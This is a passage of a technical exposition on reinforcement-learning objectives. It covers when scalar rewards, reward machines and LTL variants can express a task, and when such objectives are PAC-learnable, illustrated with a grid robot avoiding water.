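Abel and colleagues' procedure relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then the sum of ρ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. Any requirement that one policy score higher than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard linear programming can solve a large system of these. For a set of acceptable policies, the steps are:

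1. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy.
2. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute ρ for those too.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and each policy from step 2 to be worse by at least some margin.
4. Find the rewards, within a fixed range, that make the margin as large as possible. If the margin is positive, return the rewards. If it is zero, no Markov reward exists.

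Step 2 leaves out most unacceptable policies. This is safe because any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with its value rising at each change. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these changes must eventually produce an acceptable one. The policy just before the first acceptable one is on the list, so it is already known to be worse than the acceptable policies, and the starting policy is no better. For the two posts, the list contains only red-red and blue-blue, and the largest possible margin is zero.

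The procedure runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description, which can be very long. A grid with 16 tiles and five actions has about 150 billion deterministic policies, so a designer who wanted to list the acceptable ones would need a shorter description to generate them from.

This test also needs the transition probabilities to compute ρ. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. If the designer can narrow the environment down to a finite list, such as slip probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, they can use one linear program to search for a reward that works in all of them. This step is unnecessary when preferences satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms, because the resulting reward is derived from the preferences alone. The axioms are therefore the more useful test when the learner's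 environment is unknown.

### Adding memory with a reward machine

A scalar reward can express the painting task once the state includes the colour of the left post. The designer sets the reward to 1 if the robot paints the right post the other colour and 0 if not. The task is the same, but painting the right post blue when the left is red and painting it blue when the left is blue are now different state-action pairs, so they can have different rewards. The robot also needs access to the left post's colour, or it couldn't tell which colour to use.

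Reward machines are a systematic way to add such memory. Yang uses a definition by Camacho and colleagues from 2019. Given a finite set of propositions, such as "goal" and "water", a simple reward machine consists of

- a finite set U of memory states, with a starting state u₀;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current memory state and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next memory state;
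- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns a reward to each move from one memory state to another;
- a discount factor γ.

At each step of a trajectory, the labelling function determines which propositions hold, the machine moves accordingly, and the agent collects the reward for that move. The objective is the discounted sum of these rewards.

Yang's machine for reaching the goal without touching water has three memory states. Each cell below gives the next memory state and the reward.

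| Memory state | Water | Goal, no water | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (start) | Wet, 0 | Arrived, 1 | Searching, 0 |
| Arrived | Wet, 0 | Arrived, 0 | Arrived, 0 |
| Wet | Wet, 0 | Wet, 0 | Wet, 0 |

This removes both failures of the water penalty. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the machine moves to "Wet" at step 2 of the wet route and gives no reward when the robot reaches the flag. The dry route is still worth about 0.35. Standing still also earns no reward, so the robot has no reason to stay in the corner as long as it has any chance of arriving dry.

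The machine is still a surrogate because of the discount. Suppose a shortcut along the water's edge takes 4 steps and keeps the robot dry 60% of the time, while the long route takes 10 steps and always keeps it dry. At γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.39, more than the 0.35 for the safe route. With γ = 1, the values are 0.6 and 1, which match the routes' probabilities of success. The sum of rewards then expresses exactly the looser objective, ¬water U goal, since entering water after arrival doesn't change the sum. For the stricter objective, the designer can also give a reward of −1 for the move from "Arrived" to "Wet". With γ below 1, that penalty would be discounted more heavily than the reward for arriving, so the robot would keep some reward for a failed run.

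Memory and discounting are separate problems. Memory lets rewards depend on the past, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and LTL can each express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. Discounting limits the horizon, and Yang and colleagues prove that discounted reward-machine objectives are PAC-learnable.

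The price of memory is a larger state space. An algorithm for scalar reward can treat each pair of a tile and a memory state as one state, which turns 16 tiles into 48 states. With a generative model, that triples the earlier figure of 8 million samples. A sensible learner would need fewer, because the robot slips in the same way whatever the machine's memory state, and the designer already knows how the machine moves. (Objectives that never finish, such as visiting the flag again and again, call for other kinds of automata.)

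### What finite memory cannot hold

One of Yang's example objectives is to reach the goal without stepping on water and then retrace the path to the start. Yang says that neither LTL nor any other existing specification language can express it. No reward machine can express it either if the outward path may have any length, because of the same sum that ruled out a Markov reward for the two posts.

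Suppose a machine has n memory states and reads the exact tile at every step. The robot can pause or double back, so for a large enough L, more than n different dry paths first reach the flag at step L. Two of them, P and Q, must therefore leave the machine in the same memory state. After that, the rewards it gives depend only on the way back. Let p and q be the rewards already given along P and Q, and let x and y be the discounted rewards for returning along P and along Q.

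The two correct runs, which go out and back by the same path, score p + x and q + y. The two incorrect runs, which go out by one path and back by the other, score p + y and q + x. Both pairs have the same total, so the correct runs can't both score higher than the incorrect ones. A machine with more memory states can handle longer paths, but any machine with a fixed number of states fails at some path length.

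With a deadline, finite memory is enough. If the robot has 30 steps in all, it can spend at most 15 on the way out, so a reward machine could in principle have a memory state for every possible outward path. But with up to five choices per step, there may be 30 billion such paths. A short program can check the return trip for a path of any length. It adds each tile to a list on the way out, and on the way back it compares each tile with the last entry in the list and removes that entry. A reward machine can't keep such a list, because the list has no fixed maximum size.

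Retracing satisfies the first four axioms. An objective that gives 1 to a correct run and 0 to any other has a well-defined expected value, so a reward based on the full history exists. Only the fifth axiom fails, and no finite amount of added memory fixes this.

### A procedure for the designer

These results suggest an order of steps for checking whether a scalar reward is enough for a given task.

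1. **List preferences between whole runs, and between gambles on them.** Include runs that the robot is unlikely to produce, such as entering the water after reaching the flag, arriving after a million steps, or never leaving the corner.
2. **Test the first four axioms.** Look for pairs that the designer can't rank, cycles, limits on averages, and absolute priorities. One odd answer may be a mistake, so ask again. If a violation is deliberate, no reward summed and averaged over runs will represent the preferences, and adding memory of the run won't help. (A reward with several components may still be useful. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies.)
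3. **Test the fifth axiom.** Put the same first step in front of two histories. If their order reverses, or if indifference turns into a preference, find the fact about the past that explains it, such as "the left post is red" or "the robot has already arrived". Add that fact to the state and test again.
4. **Work out the rewards and discounts.** The reward r(t) is the value of a history that consists of t alone. Comparing a longer history with and without t at the front then gives γ(t). If γ has to be 1 on steps that can repeat forever, the reward may be exact, but the sample bounds for discounted reward don't cover it. Lowering γ to get them back makes the reward a surrogate again.
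5. **Otherwise, keep the objective in its own form.** If step 3 keeps asking for more memory, as it does with retracing, write the objective as a program that assigns numbers to trajectories. If the preferences failed in step 2, state the limit or the priority explicitly and don't fold it into a penalty.

A finite number of comparisons can expose a violation but can't prove that an axiom holds for every history. When the designer already has a formula or program for the objective, checking the equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) directly is safer, as in the flag and water examples above.

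## Testing whether an objective can be learned with a guarantee

A designer whose task doesn't fit a scalar reward can still write a program that scores trajectories. Researchers can show that such an objective is PAC-learnable by inventing an algorithm for it and proving that the algorithm works in every environment. Yang and colleagues offer a test that needs only the objective. If the objective is uniformly continuous, it is PAC-learnable, with a bound on the number of samples. If it is also computable, the bound can cover the learner's computation too.

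### How much the distant future can matter

A function is continuous if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, so the test needs a distance between trajectories. Under the standard definition, two trajectories that share their first L steps and then differ are 2⁻ᴸ apart. If the robot makes the same first ten moves and slips in the same way in two runs, the distance between the runs is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, even if one run then reaches the flag and the other ends in the water.

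An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H(ε) such that any two trajectories with the same first H(ε) steps have values within ε of each other. For discounted reward between 0 and 1, H(ε) is the cutoff from before, 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. For the task with a 15-step deadline, 15 steps are enough however small ε is. For F goal ∧ G ¬water, no horizon works, because a robot that has stayed in its corner for any number of steps can still end up with a value of 1 or 0.

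If an objective takes only the values 0 and 1, two values that differ by at most ½ must be equal. Such an objective is therefore uniformly continuous only if the first N steps always determine its value, for some fixed N. The LTL formulas that meet this condition are exactly the finitary ones, so the test agrees with the earlier theorem about LTL. The test also covers objectives with values between 0 and 1, and objectives that LTL can't express.

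### Programs that read a trajectory

The version of the test that counts only samples ignores computation. It treats the objective as an oracle that takes in a whole infinite trajectory and returns an exact real number, which no computer can do. Type-2 computability, the branch of computability theory that deals with infinite inputs, instead considers a program that reads the trajectory one step at a time. Given a precision n, the program must eventually stop and return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. The objective is computable if one program does this for every trajectory and every n. For discounted reward, the program reads until the remaining rewards can change the total by less than 2⁻ⁿ, then returns the sum so far.

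Every computable objective is uniformly continuous. The program reads only a finite prefix of a trajectory before it answers, so it gives the same answer for every trajectory with that prefix. Each answer is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value, so the true values of any two such trajectories are at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ apart. A single prefix length is enough for all trajectories. Otherwise, there would be prefixes of every length after which the program was still reading. Each prefix can continue in only finitely many ways, so one could extend an unfinished prefix step by step, always choosing a continuation with arbitrarily long unfinished extensions. The result would be a trajectory on which the program never answers, but it must answer on every trajectory.

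This argument requires finitely many states and actions. If the reward at a step could be arbitrarily large, the discounted sum would have no common horizon, because a large enough late reward outweighs any discount. Once the designer has fixed a finite grid and its rewards, there is a largest reward, so a common horizon exists.

The argument also shows how to compute a horizon. A designer can run the program on every sequence of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until reaching a length at which the program never tries to read past the end. For ε = 0.1, a precision of n = 5 is enough, since 2 · 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.06. This method is useful for proofs, but 16 tiles and five actions already give about 10¹⁹ sequences of length 10, so in practice a designer should work out the horizon by hand.

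If the environment is known and the horizon H is computable, an algorithm can also calculate the value of any policy program to a chosen accuracy by following every possible run for H steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that for other objectives, which satisfy certain conditions on how they rank behavior, no single algorithm can approximate the value of every policy program to any requested accuracy, even in a class of just two deterministic worlds. Longer prefixes of the runs may still give better lower bounds on the value, but there is no general rule for when the algorithm should stop.

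A designer can easily make an objective uncomputable by accident by giving it a sharp threshold. Yang cites the classical result that no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, or whether one is at most the other. Suppose the designer wants a value of 1 if the robot's discounted energy use is at most 5, and 0 otherwise. As long as the total stays at exactly 5, the program can never return a value, because any later move would break the limit.

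A ramp solves this, for example a value that is 1 up to a total of 5 and then falls linearly to 0 at 5.1. If the robot uses at most 1 unit of energy per step and γ is 0.9, the horizon for ε = 0.1 is 66 steps. Making the ramp ten times steeper raises the horizon to 88 steps. The ramp changes the objective only for runs whose total falls between 5 and the end of the ramp, so the designer can decide whether that change matters.

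### From a horizon to a learning algorithm

The proof turns any uniformly continuous objective into an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon.

1. Choose a small error ε′ and find H(ε′), written H from here on.
2. Cut the objective at H. For every possible sequence of H steps, pick one continuation, such as the same tile and action repeated forever. Give every trajectory that starts with this sequence the value of the one with the chosen continuation. This changes the value of each trajectory by at most ε′.
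3. Treat histories as states. The robot's state is now the full list of tiles and actions so far, and each action makes the list longer.
4. Pay nothing before step H. At step H, pay the value of the cut objective.
5. Run a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon reward. Yang and colleagues use ORLC, the algorithm with policy certificates.

The continuation in step 2 may be physically impossible, because the robot might have to jump from the far side of the grid back to its corner. This isn't a problem, because the objective assigns a number to every sequence, including impossible ones. When histories are used as states, the reward in step 4 is scalar. To sample from the new problem, the robot acts in the real environment for H steps and then resets.

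The number of samples depends on ε, δ, H and the numbers of states and actions. H comes from the objective alone, so the designer can calculate the bound in advance. If the objective is computable, a program can also find H and evaluate the reward at the end of each episode, which gives the second half of the theorem.

The errors add up as follows. Let V be the value of a policy under the original objective and Ṽ its value under the cut one, with an asterisk for the best value that policies can achieve. If the learner returns a policy π that is ε′-optimal for the cut objective, then

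V(π) ≥ Ṽ(π) − ε′ ≥ Ṽ* − 2ε′ ≥ V* − 3ε′.

The cut adds an error of ε′ twice, because the cut objective may overestimate the value of the learned policy and underestimate that of the best one. Both the thesis and the 2023 paper give the total error as 2ε′ and set ε′ to ε/2. In general the total is 3ε′, so ε′ has to be ε/3, which changes only the constant in the bound. The smaller total is correct when the cut objective never overestimates the value of a trajectory, because the first inequality then adds no error.

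After step H, the learned policy may do anything, because the learner received no reward for its behavior there and the proof only ensures that this behavior can't lower the policy's value by much. A policy learned for one ε may therefore be useless for a smaller one, a limit that Steier points out for single-ε guarantees in general.

### A deadline that can strike at any step

Yang illustrates the test with a random deadline. The robot must reach the flag without touching water, and time runs out with probability 1/15 after each step, so the robot has 15 steps on average. The value of a trajectory is the probability that, when time runs out, the robot has reached the flag and hasn't touched water. LTL can't express this objective because an LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory.

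Let γ = 14/15, the chance that the deadline does not strike after a given step. If the robot first reaches the flag at step g and first touches water at a later step b, the value is

γᵍ − γᵇ.

If the robot never touches water, the second term is 0. If it touches water before reaching the flag, the whole value is 0. A robot that reaches the flag at step 10 and stays dry scores about 0.50. If it instead enters the water at step 20, it scores about 0.25, because the deadline may fall between the two events.

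Two trajectories with the same first H steps can differ in value only if the deadline comes after step H, which has probability (14/15)ᴴ. For ε = 0.1, the error ε′ is 1/30, and the shortest sufficient horizon is H = 50, since (14/15)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.032. The designer can reduce H to 44 by choosing a continuation on a water tile in step 2 of the proof, because the cut objective then never overestimates a trajectory's value and ε′ = 0.05 is enough.

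The objective passes the test if the deadline always comes eventually and the designer can compute its probabilities. The average deadline doesn't have to be finite, although Yang's informal explanation mentions a known, finite average. Suppose the chance that time has not run out after t steps is 1/(1 + log₂ t), which falls so slowly that the average is infinite. The objective still passes the test, but the horizon for ε′ = 1/30 is 2²⁹, or about 540 million steps.

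### Why learnable doesn't mean cheap

With 16 tiles and five actions, there are 80 possible tile-action pairs at each step and about 10⁹⁵ histories of 50 steps. Most of these are impossible because the robot can only move to neighbouring tiles, but even with at most five next tiles per action, up to 10⁷⁰ histories remain. ORLC's bound grows at least in proportion to the number of states, so the algorithm in the proof could never finish, even on this small grid.

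The same task needs only three memory states, "Searching", "Arrived" and "Wet", as in the earlier reward machine. With a discount factor of γ = 14/15 and a reward of 1/15 at every step spent in "Arrived", the discounted rewards from step g up to the step before b add up to exactly γᵍ − γᵇ. Combining the memory states with the 16 tiles gives 48 states. With a generative model, the minimax rate gives 360,000 samples for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simulator that produces a thousand transitions per second would generate these in six minutes.

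The way the machine assigns rewards also affects this figure. Giving 1 on arrival and −1 on the move from "Arrived" to "Wet" leaves the value of every trajectory unchanged, but single rewards now range from −1 to 1, and the same formula gives 324 million samples. The figure rises even though the task is no harder, because the formula takes the range of a single reward as its input and uses the worst case for how often such a reward can occur.

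A random deadline also needs fewer states than a fixed one. With a fixed deadline of 15 steps, the machine has to count steps, which multiplies the 48 states by about 15. Littman and colleagues chose random deadlines partly because the extra states then represent only events and not the passage of time.

Even for tasks with no small machine, the astronomical number of samples comes from the proof method. ORLC learns about each history separately, although the robot slips the same way on a given tile however it got there. A learner could instead estimate the slips for the 80 tile-action pairs and plan in the resulting model. For an objective between 0 and 1 that depends on only H steps, the argument behind the simulation lemma bounds the error in every policy's estimated value by H·d, where d is the largest error in any next-state distribution. With a generative model and H = 50, this takes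 roughly 10 billion samples, which is large but feasible.

The computation needed for planning is harder to reduce, because the best action may depend on the whole history. For example, the task of reaching the flag dry and retracing the path before a random deadline passes the test with the same horizon as the simpler task, even though no reward machine expresses it exactly. The learner needs no more samples to model the grid, but a general-purpose planner may have to consider each possible outward path.

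The PAC definition allows such high sample complexity because its bound need not be polynomial. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which sample complexity must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. Even this standard would not exclude the slow-falling deadline, whose horizon grows exponentially in 1/ε, because the polynomial may include the horizon. A designer should therefore calculate the horizon H(ε) before relying on a proof of learnability.

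Efficient learning also requires structure. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a classical "no free lunch" result that efficient PAC learning is impossible without some restriction on the environment or the policies, even with a generative model. The restriction can be, for example, a limit on the state space, the horizon or the class of policies. The grid has an enormous set of histories but a small state space, and a learner has to use that small state space to keep the problem manageable.

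### Reward machines and Bozkurt's surrogate

Reward machines pass the test for the same reason discounted reward does. The program runs the machine up to the horizon and returns the discounted sum. Yang notes that the result also covers machines whose rewards are random or depend on the environment's state.

The horizon formula in Yang's code needs a small correction because it divides by log₂ γ rounded up to a whole number, which is 0 for every γ between ½ and 1. Removing the rounding, or using any longer horizon, fixes the program, and the theorem is unaffected.

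In 2020, Alper Kamil Bozkurt and co-authors proposed a surrogate for LTL formulas. An automaton built from the formula gives discounted rewards, with one discount factor in accepting states and another elsewhere. The automaton sometimes allows more than one move, and the objective's value is the one obtained with the best choices. To compute it, Yang's program tries every sequence of choices up to a horizon and keeps the highest total. Both discount factors are below 1, so rewards beyond the horizon barely affect the value, and the objective passes the test. If the larger factor is 0.999, Yang's bound gives a horizon of about 9,200 steps for ε = 0.1.

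That guarantee applies to the surrogate. The surrogate's optimal policies become optimal for the original formula only as the discount factors approach 1, which makes the horizon grow without limit. So a non-finitary formula can have a series of PAC-learnable surrogates without being PAC-learnable itself.

### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues instead changed the logic. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), each "eventually", "always" and "until" operator has a probability θ of expiring at every step. F_θ goal means that the robot reaches the flag before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬water means that the robot avoids the water until the operator expires. (They write μ, which is the probability of surviving a step in one of their constructions and of expiring in another.) The value of a trajectory is the probability that it satisfies the formula.

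This makes the logic tolerant of small errors in the model. Suppose the robot stands on a dry platform that tips it into the water with probability q at each step. Under plain G ¬water, the value is 1 if q is 0, and 0 for any q above 0. Under G_θ ¬water, the value is θ/(θ + q − θq). With θ = 0.1, an overlooked q of 0.001 lowers the value from 1 to 0.99. In Littman and colleagues' example of the trap, the right action still has the highest value under ¬bad U_θ goal for every slip probability below 1.

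To prove that GLTL passes the test, Yang and colleagues give each operator its own independent sequence of expiry events. If all the operators expire at the same step, nothing after that step can affect the formula's truth. The probability that this hasn't happened within H steps is

(1 − θ₁θ₂ … θₖ)ᴴ,

where k is the number of operators. This goes to 0, so a horizon exists for every ε.

The bound can be very loose. For two operators with θ = 1/15 and ε′ = 1/30, it gives a horizon of 764 steps, and a third operator raises this to about 11,500. For F_θ goal ∧ G_θ ¬water, 60 steps are enough, because each operator must expire at some point but the two need not expire at the same step.

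Yang says the task with the random deadline belongs to GLTL, but the obvious formula, F_θ goal ∧ G_θ ¬water, expresses a different objective because its two operators expire separately. Suppose that on a larger grid, one route enters the water at step 20 and reaches the flag at step 22, while a dry route takes 40 steps. With one shared deadline, the wet route scores 0 and the dry one about 0.06. With separate expiry, the wet route scores about 0.16, because G_θ ¬water has often expired before the robot gets wet. A robot maximizing this score would therefore go through the water. The formula ¬water U_θ goal avoids this problem because it has only one operator, though it doesn't penalize entering water after reaching the flag.

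In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues object that GLTL's meaning is unclear when operators are nested. (Yang and colleagues define one meaning through their expiry events.) Alur and colleagues study discounted LTL, a logic proposed by Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman that has no random expiry. "Eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first holds at step n, "always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and "and" takes the lower of two values. Events after step H can change a formula's value by at most λᴴ, where λ is the formula's largest discount factor. With λ = 14/15, a horizon of 50 steps is therefore enough for ε′ = 1/30, however many operators the formula has.

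Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable and that its optimal policies may need infinite memory when operators have different discount factors. These results are compatible because a PAC algorithm only has to find an ε-optimal policy, and the proof by histories shows that remembering H(ε′) steps is enough for that. When all the discount factors are equal, a reward machine can express the formula, and finite memory is enough for an optimal policy.

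That memory can still be large. Suppose the designer asks the robot both to stay dry forever and to get wet eventually, each with λ = 0.99. These requests contradict each other, but discounting turns them into a compromise that the designer may never have considered. If the robot first gets wet at step k, the two values are 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, and the lower of the two is highest at k = 69. The robot therefore has to count 69 steps, although the formula doesn't specify a number of steps.

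### Learnable objectives that fail the test

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Yang shows this with two examples, the first in a world with two labels, a and b. The objective is 0 for the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other sequence. It isn't continuous, because a trajectory can match that sequence for any number of steps and then depart from it, which changes its value from 0 to 1.

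The objective is PAC-learnable because an algorithm can return any policy that depends only on the current state, without taking any samples. Such a policy turns the environment into a finite Markov chain, which produces the special sequence with probability 0, so the policy has value 1, the highest possible. Yang also argues from finite Markov chains, but concludes that all policies have value 1 and there is nothing to learn. This isn't true of all policies, because Yang's definition lets a policy depend on the whole history. If the agent can choose its labels, such a policy can count the a's and produce the special sequence every time, so its value is 0.

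The second example adds an uncomputable number to a computable objective. Yang uses Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly generated program eventually halts, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. This makes the objective uncomputable, but adding the same number to every trajectory's value doesn't change which policies are ε-optimal, so the learner can ignore it. The new objective is still uniformly continuous, so it shows only that computability isn't necessary, whereas the first example shows that continuity isn't either.

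Both examples are artificial, and Yang conjectures that the test covers most, if not all, of the PAC-learnable objectives in the literature. The conjecture concerns objectives that give each trajectory a number and judge a policy by the average. Some risk measures don't work this way, and a different kind of continuity matters for them. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies measures that use a utility function to score uncertain rewards. It proves that PAC bounds are impossible for essentially all such functions that take an infinite value somewhere. The proof uses simple environments whose values jump when one parameter changes slightly.

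If an ordinary objective fails the test because it has no horizon, that strongly suggests, but does not prove, that no algorithm can learn it. Proving that requires a separate argument, such as the one Yang and colleagues gave for LTL formulas that are not finitary.

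## Why objectives about an unlimited future fail the test

For LTL, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* gives a complete answer: a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For every other formula, the paper constructs a pair of small environments that call for opposite behavior and that no algorithm can reliably tell apart with a number of samples fixed in advance. (Rajeev Alur and co-authors proved a related theorem at about the same time, but their proof covers only a single safety formula.)

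### The classes of LTL formulas

In 1987, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into classes by how often a trajectory must pass a test. The test is applied after every step to the trajectory so far.

| Class | The trajectory must pass | Everyday task | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | at one fixed step | A robotic arm drops an item exactly two steps after the start | X X drop |
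| Guarantee | at least once | A car eventually gets to the top of a hill | F goal |
| Safety | at every step | A cart keeps a pole upright | G up |
| Obligation | a combination of guarantee and safety conditions | The robot reaches the flag and never touches water | F goal ∧ G ¬water |
| Persistence | at all but finitely many steps | A pendulum swings up and eventually stays up | F G up |
| Recurrence | infinitely often | A monitoring program never stops running health checks | G F check |
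| Reactivity | a combination of recurrence and persistence conditions | A process that is ready again and again gets to run again and again | G F ready ⇒ G F run |

Most of these tasks come from a table in Yang's thesis. Yang writes the last one as G (F enabled ⇒ F scheduled). This formula holds only if a run follows every request, so it is a recurrence formula.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table, except that guarantee and safety don't contain each other, and neither do persistence and recurrence. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are in both guarantee and safety. For example, the 15-step deadline is in both because the robot's success or failure is final by step 15. The looser formula ¬water U goal is in guarantee but not in safety. A robot that reaches the flag dry has satisfied it for good, but one that wanders over dry tiles forever violates it without ever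 reaching a step at which failure is certain.

A formula's class depends on its meaning, not on which operators it contains. For example, F goal ∨ G ¬goal is true of every trajectory, so it is finitary, and an algorithm can learn it by returning any policy.

### Two mirror-image environments

Suppose the robot stands on an icy tile and can try to leave it by going east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the robot slides back to the tile. In environment A, east leads to the flag and west leads to a pit, and the robot can never leave either one. Environment B swaps the flag and the pit. The learner doesn't know p or which environment it is in.

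The objective is F goal. In A, a robot that always goes east reaches the flag with probability 1, however small p is, because it has unlimited tries. Always going west does the same in B. The best possible value is therefore 1 in both environments.

The learner cannot tell the two environments apart until it sees the robot leave the tile. The proof uses this to bound the number of samples N.

1. Under any policy, the robot eventually leaves the tile with probability 1, and the chance that it leaves to the east is the same in A and B. Leaving to the east means success in A and failure in B, and leaving to the west means the reverse. The policy's probabilities of success in A and B therefore add up to 1. If ε is below ½, the policy can be ε-optimal in only one of them.
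2. Suppose every attempt in the sample failed. Such samples have the same distribution in A and B, so the algorithm chooses its policy in the same way in both. Its chances of returning an ε-optimal policy in A and in B then add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them the chance is at most ½.
3. The probability that all N samples miss the exits is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the environments, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

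The PAC condition allows a failure probability of at most δ, so ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ. For δ below ½, taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

where the inequality changes direction because log(1 − p) is negative. For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 161 samples at p = 0.01, 1,609 at p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million at p = one in a million.

The bound doesn't contain ε, so it stays the same even if the designer accepts a policy that succeeds slightly more than half the time. It also doesn't depend on the size of the environment, which here has only three states and two actions. Suppose the designer calculates from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions that a billion samples are enough. If p is 10⁻¹¹, about 99% of training runs with a billion samples contain no exit, and in at least one of the environments A and B, the algorithm fails in at least 49% of runs. A generative model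 doesn't help, because the robot already starts on the only tile that matters.

The paper requires the number of samples to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|. The argument rules out every bound that depends only on these quantities, polynomial or not, so the result also holds under the more lenient definition of PAC-learnability.

"Never enter the pit" fails for the same reason, since the robot always ends up either in the pit or at the flag. Average reward per step also fails. If the flag gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the long-run average is 1 for a robot that ends up there and 0 for one that ends up in the pit. Guarantees for average reward therefore need extra information, such as a mixing time.

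### What a deadline changes

If the robot instead has only 15 steps to reach the flag, the best policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, which is below 0.1 whenever p is less than about 0.007. At ε = 0.1, every policy is then ε-optimal, so the algorithm may return any of them. If p is larger, the robot has at least a 90% chance of leaving the icy tile at least once in 330 attempts, and one exit is enough to tell A from B.

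With a deadline, a transition too rare to appear in a large enough sample is also too rare to affect the value much. Discounting has a similar effect. With a reward of 1 for reaching the flag, γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, even the best policy has a value of only about 0.0001. Under F goal, the same transition raises the value from 0 to 1.

### From one formula to all non-finitary formulas

The proof extends to other formulas because each of them has what the paper calls an uncommittable word. A word is an infinite sequence of labels, such as "up, up, down, …". Take a word that starts with a finite sequence a and then repeats a finite sequence b forever, and suppose that it satisfies the formula. It is uncommittable if there are finite sequences c and d such that the word

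a, then b repeated i times, then c, then d forever

violates the formula for every i. A word that violates the formula is uncommittable if a departure of this kind satisfies it for every i.

The word "up forever" is uncommittable for G up because the pole can still fall after any number of steps. The word "no goal, forever" is uncommittable for F goal because the car can still reach the top after any number of failures. G F check also has uncommittable words, because a program that has run a million health checks can still stop running them. The robot's formula, F goal ∧ G ¬water, has an uncommittable word that satisfies it, "flag, then dry forever", and one that violates it, "dry forever without the flag".

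The environments replace the icy tile with a chain of states labelled a and then b. At the end of b, either action sends the robot back to the start of b with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the robot leaves through one of two exits, depending on its action. One exit leads to a separate loop labelled b, and the other leads to states labelled c, followed by a loop labelled d. In the mirror-image environment, the actions lead to the opposite exits. If the original word satisfies the formula, a trajectory satisfies it exactly when the robot reaches the separate b loop. If the original word violates the formula, the robot has to reach the d loop instead. The task is equivalent to F goal, so the same lower bound applies.

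It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Any LTL formula can be turned into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that reads labels and accepts or rejects a word according to which memory states it visits infinitely often. Suppose a formula is not in the guarantee class. Its automaton must then have an accepting loop that is reachable from the start and has a path to a rejecting loop. There are only two alternatives:

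- If the automaton can't reach any accepting loop, the formula is never true. This makes it finitary, and therefore a guarantee formula.
- If it can reach accepting loops but can't get from them to a rejecting loop, the formula is certain to be true as soon as the automaton enters an accepting loop. This also makes it a guarantee formula.

Both contradict the assumption. Then a, b, c and d are the labels on the path to the accepting loop, the accepting loop, the path to the rejecting loop and the rejecting loop, respectively. The same argument, with "accepting" and "rejecting" swapped, covers formulas outside the safety class. A non-finitary formula is outside at least one of the two classes, so it always has an uncommittable word.

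### Turning a finitary formula into a reward

The other half of the theorem is that finitary formulas are learnable. The proof turns the formula into an automaton that reads labels and ends in either an "accept" state or a "reject" state. A finitary formula's automaton has no loops except at these final states, so the length of the longest path to one of them gives the horizon H. The automaton then serves as a reward machine that gives an undiscounted reward of 1 on entering "accept". The expected total reward over H steps is the probability of satisfying the formula, so ORLC can learn a near-optimal policy.

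For the 15-step task, the automaton has to track the step number and whether the robot has reached the flag, which takes about 32 states. On a grid with 16 tiles, this makes about 500 combined states. In the solution Yang outlines for the same task, the learner instead remembers the last 15 tiles, which gives about 10¹⁸ possible sequences. Even with 500 states and ε = 0.1, the paper's bound for ORLC is more than 600 billion transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simulator producing a thousand transitions per second would take about 20 years to generate that many. As with reward machines, a learner that uses what it knows about how the automaton moves would need far fewer transitions.

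In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and 2 to the power of 2⁵ is about 4 billion. An automaton that large can make learning hopeless in practice, but it doesn't affect whether the formula is learnable, because the designer fixes the formula first and its automaton then has a constant size.

However, a formula's length alone is a poor guide to the size of its automaton. In the form Yang gives, "stay upright for 100 steps" has 100 terms, the last containing 99 X's, but the automaton only has to count to 100. Bounded LTL, which David Henriques and co-authors used for reinforcement learning in 2012, allows shorter formulas for such deadlines.

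### How published algorithms behave

The theorem means that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on p. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* also reports an experiment that tests how strongly this dependence affects existing algorithms. The experiment combines five published methods for turning LTL formulas into rewards with three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA), for 15 learners in all.

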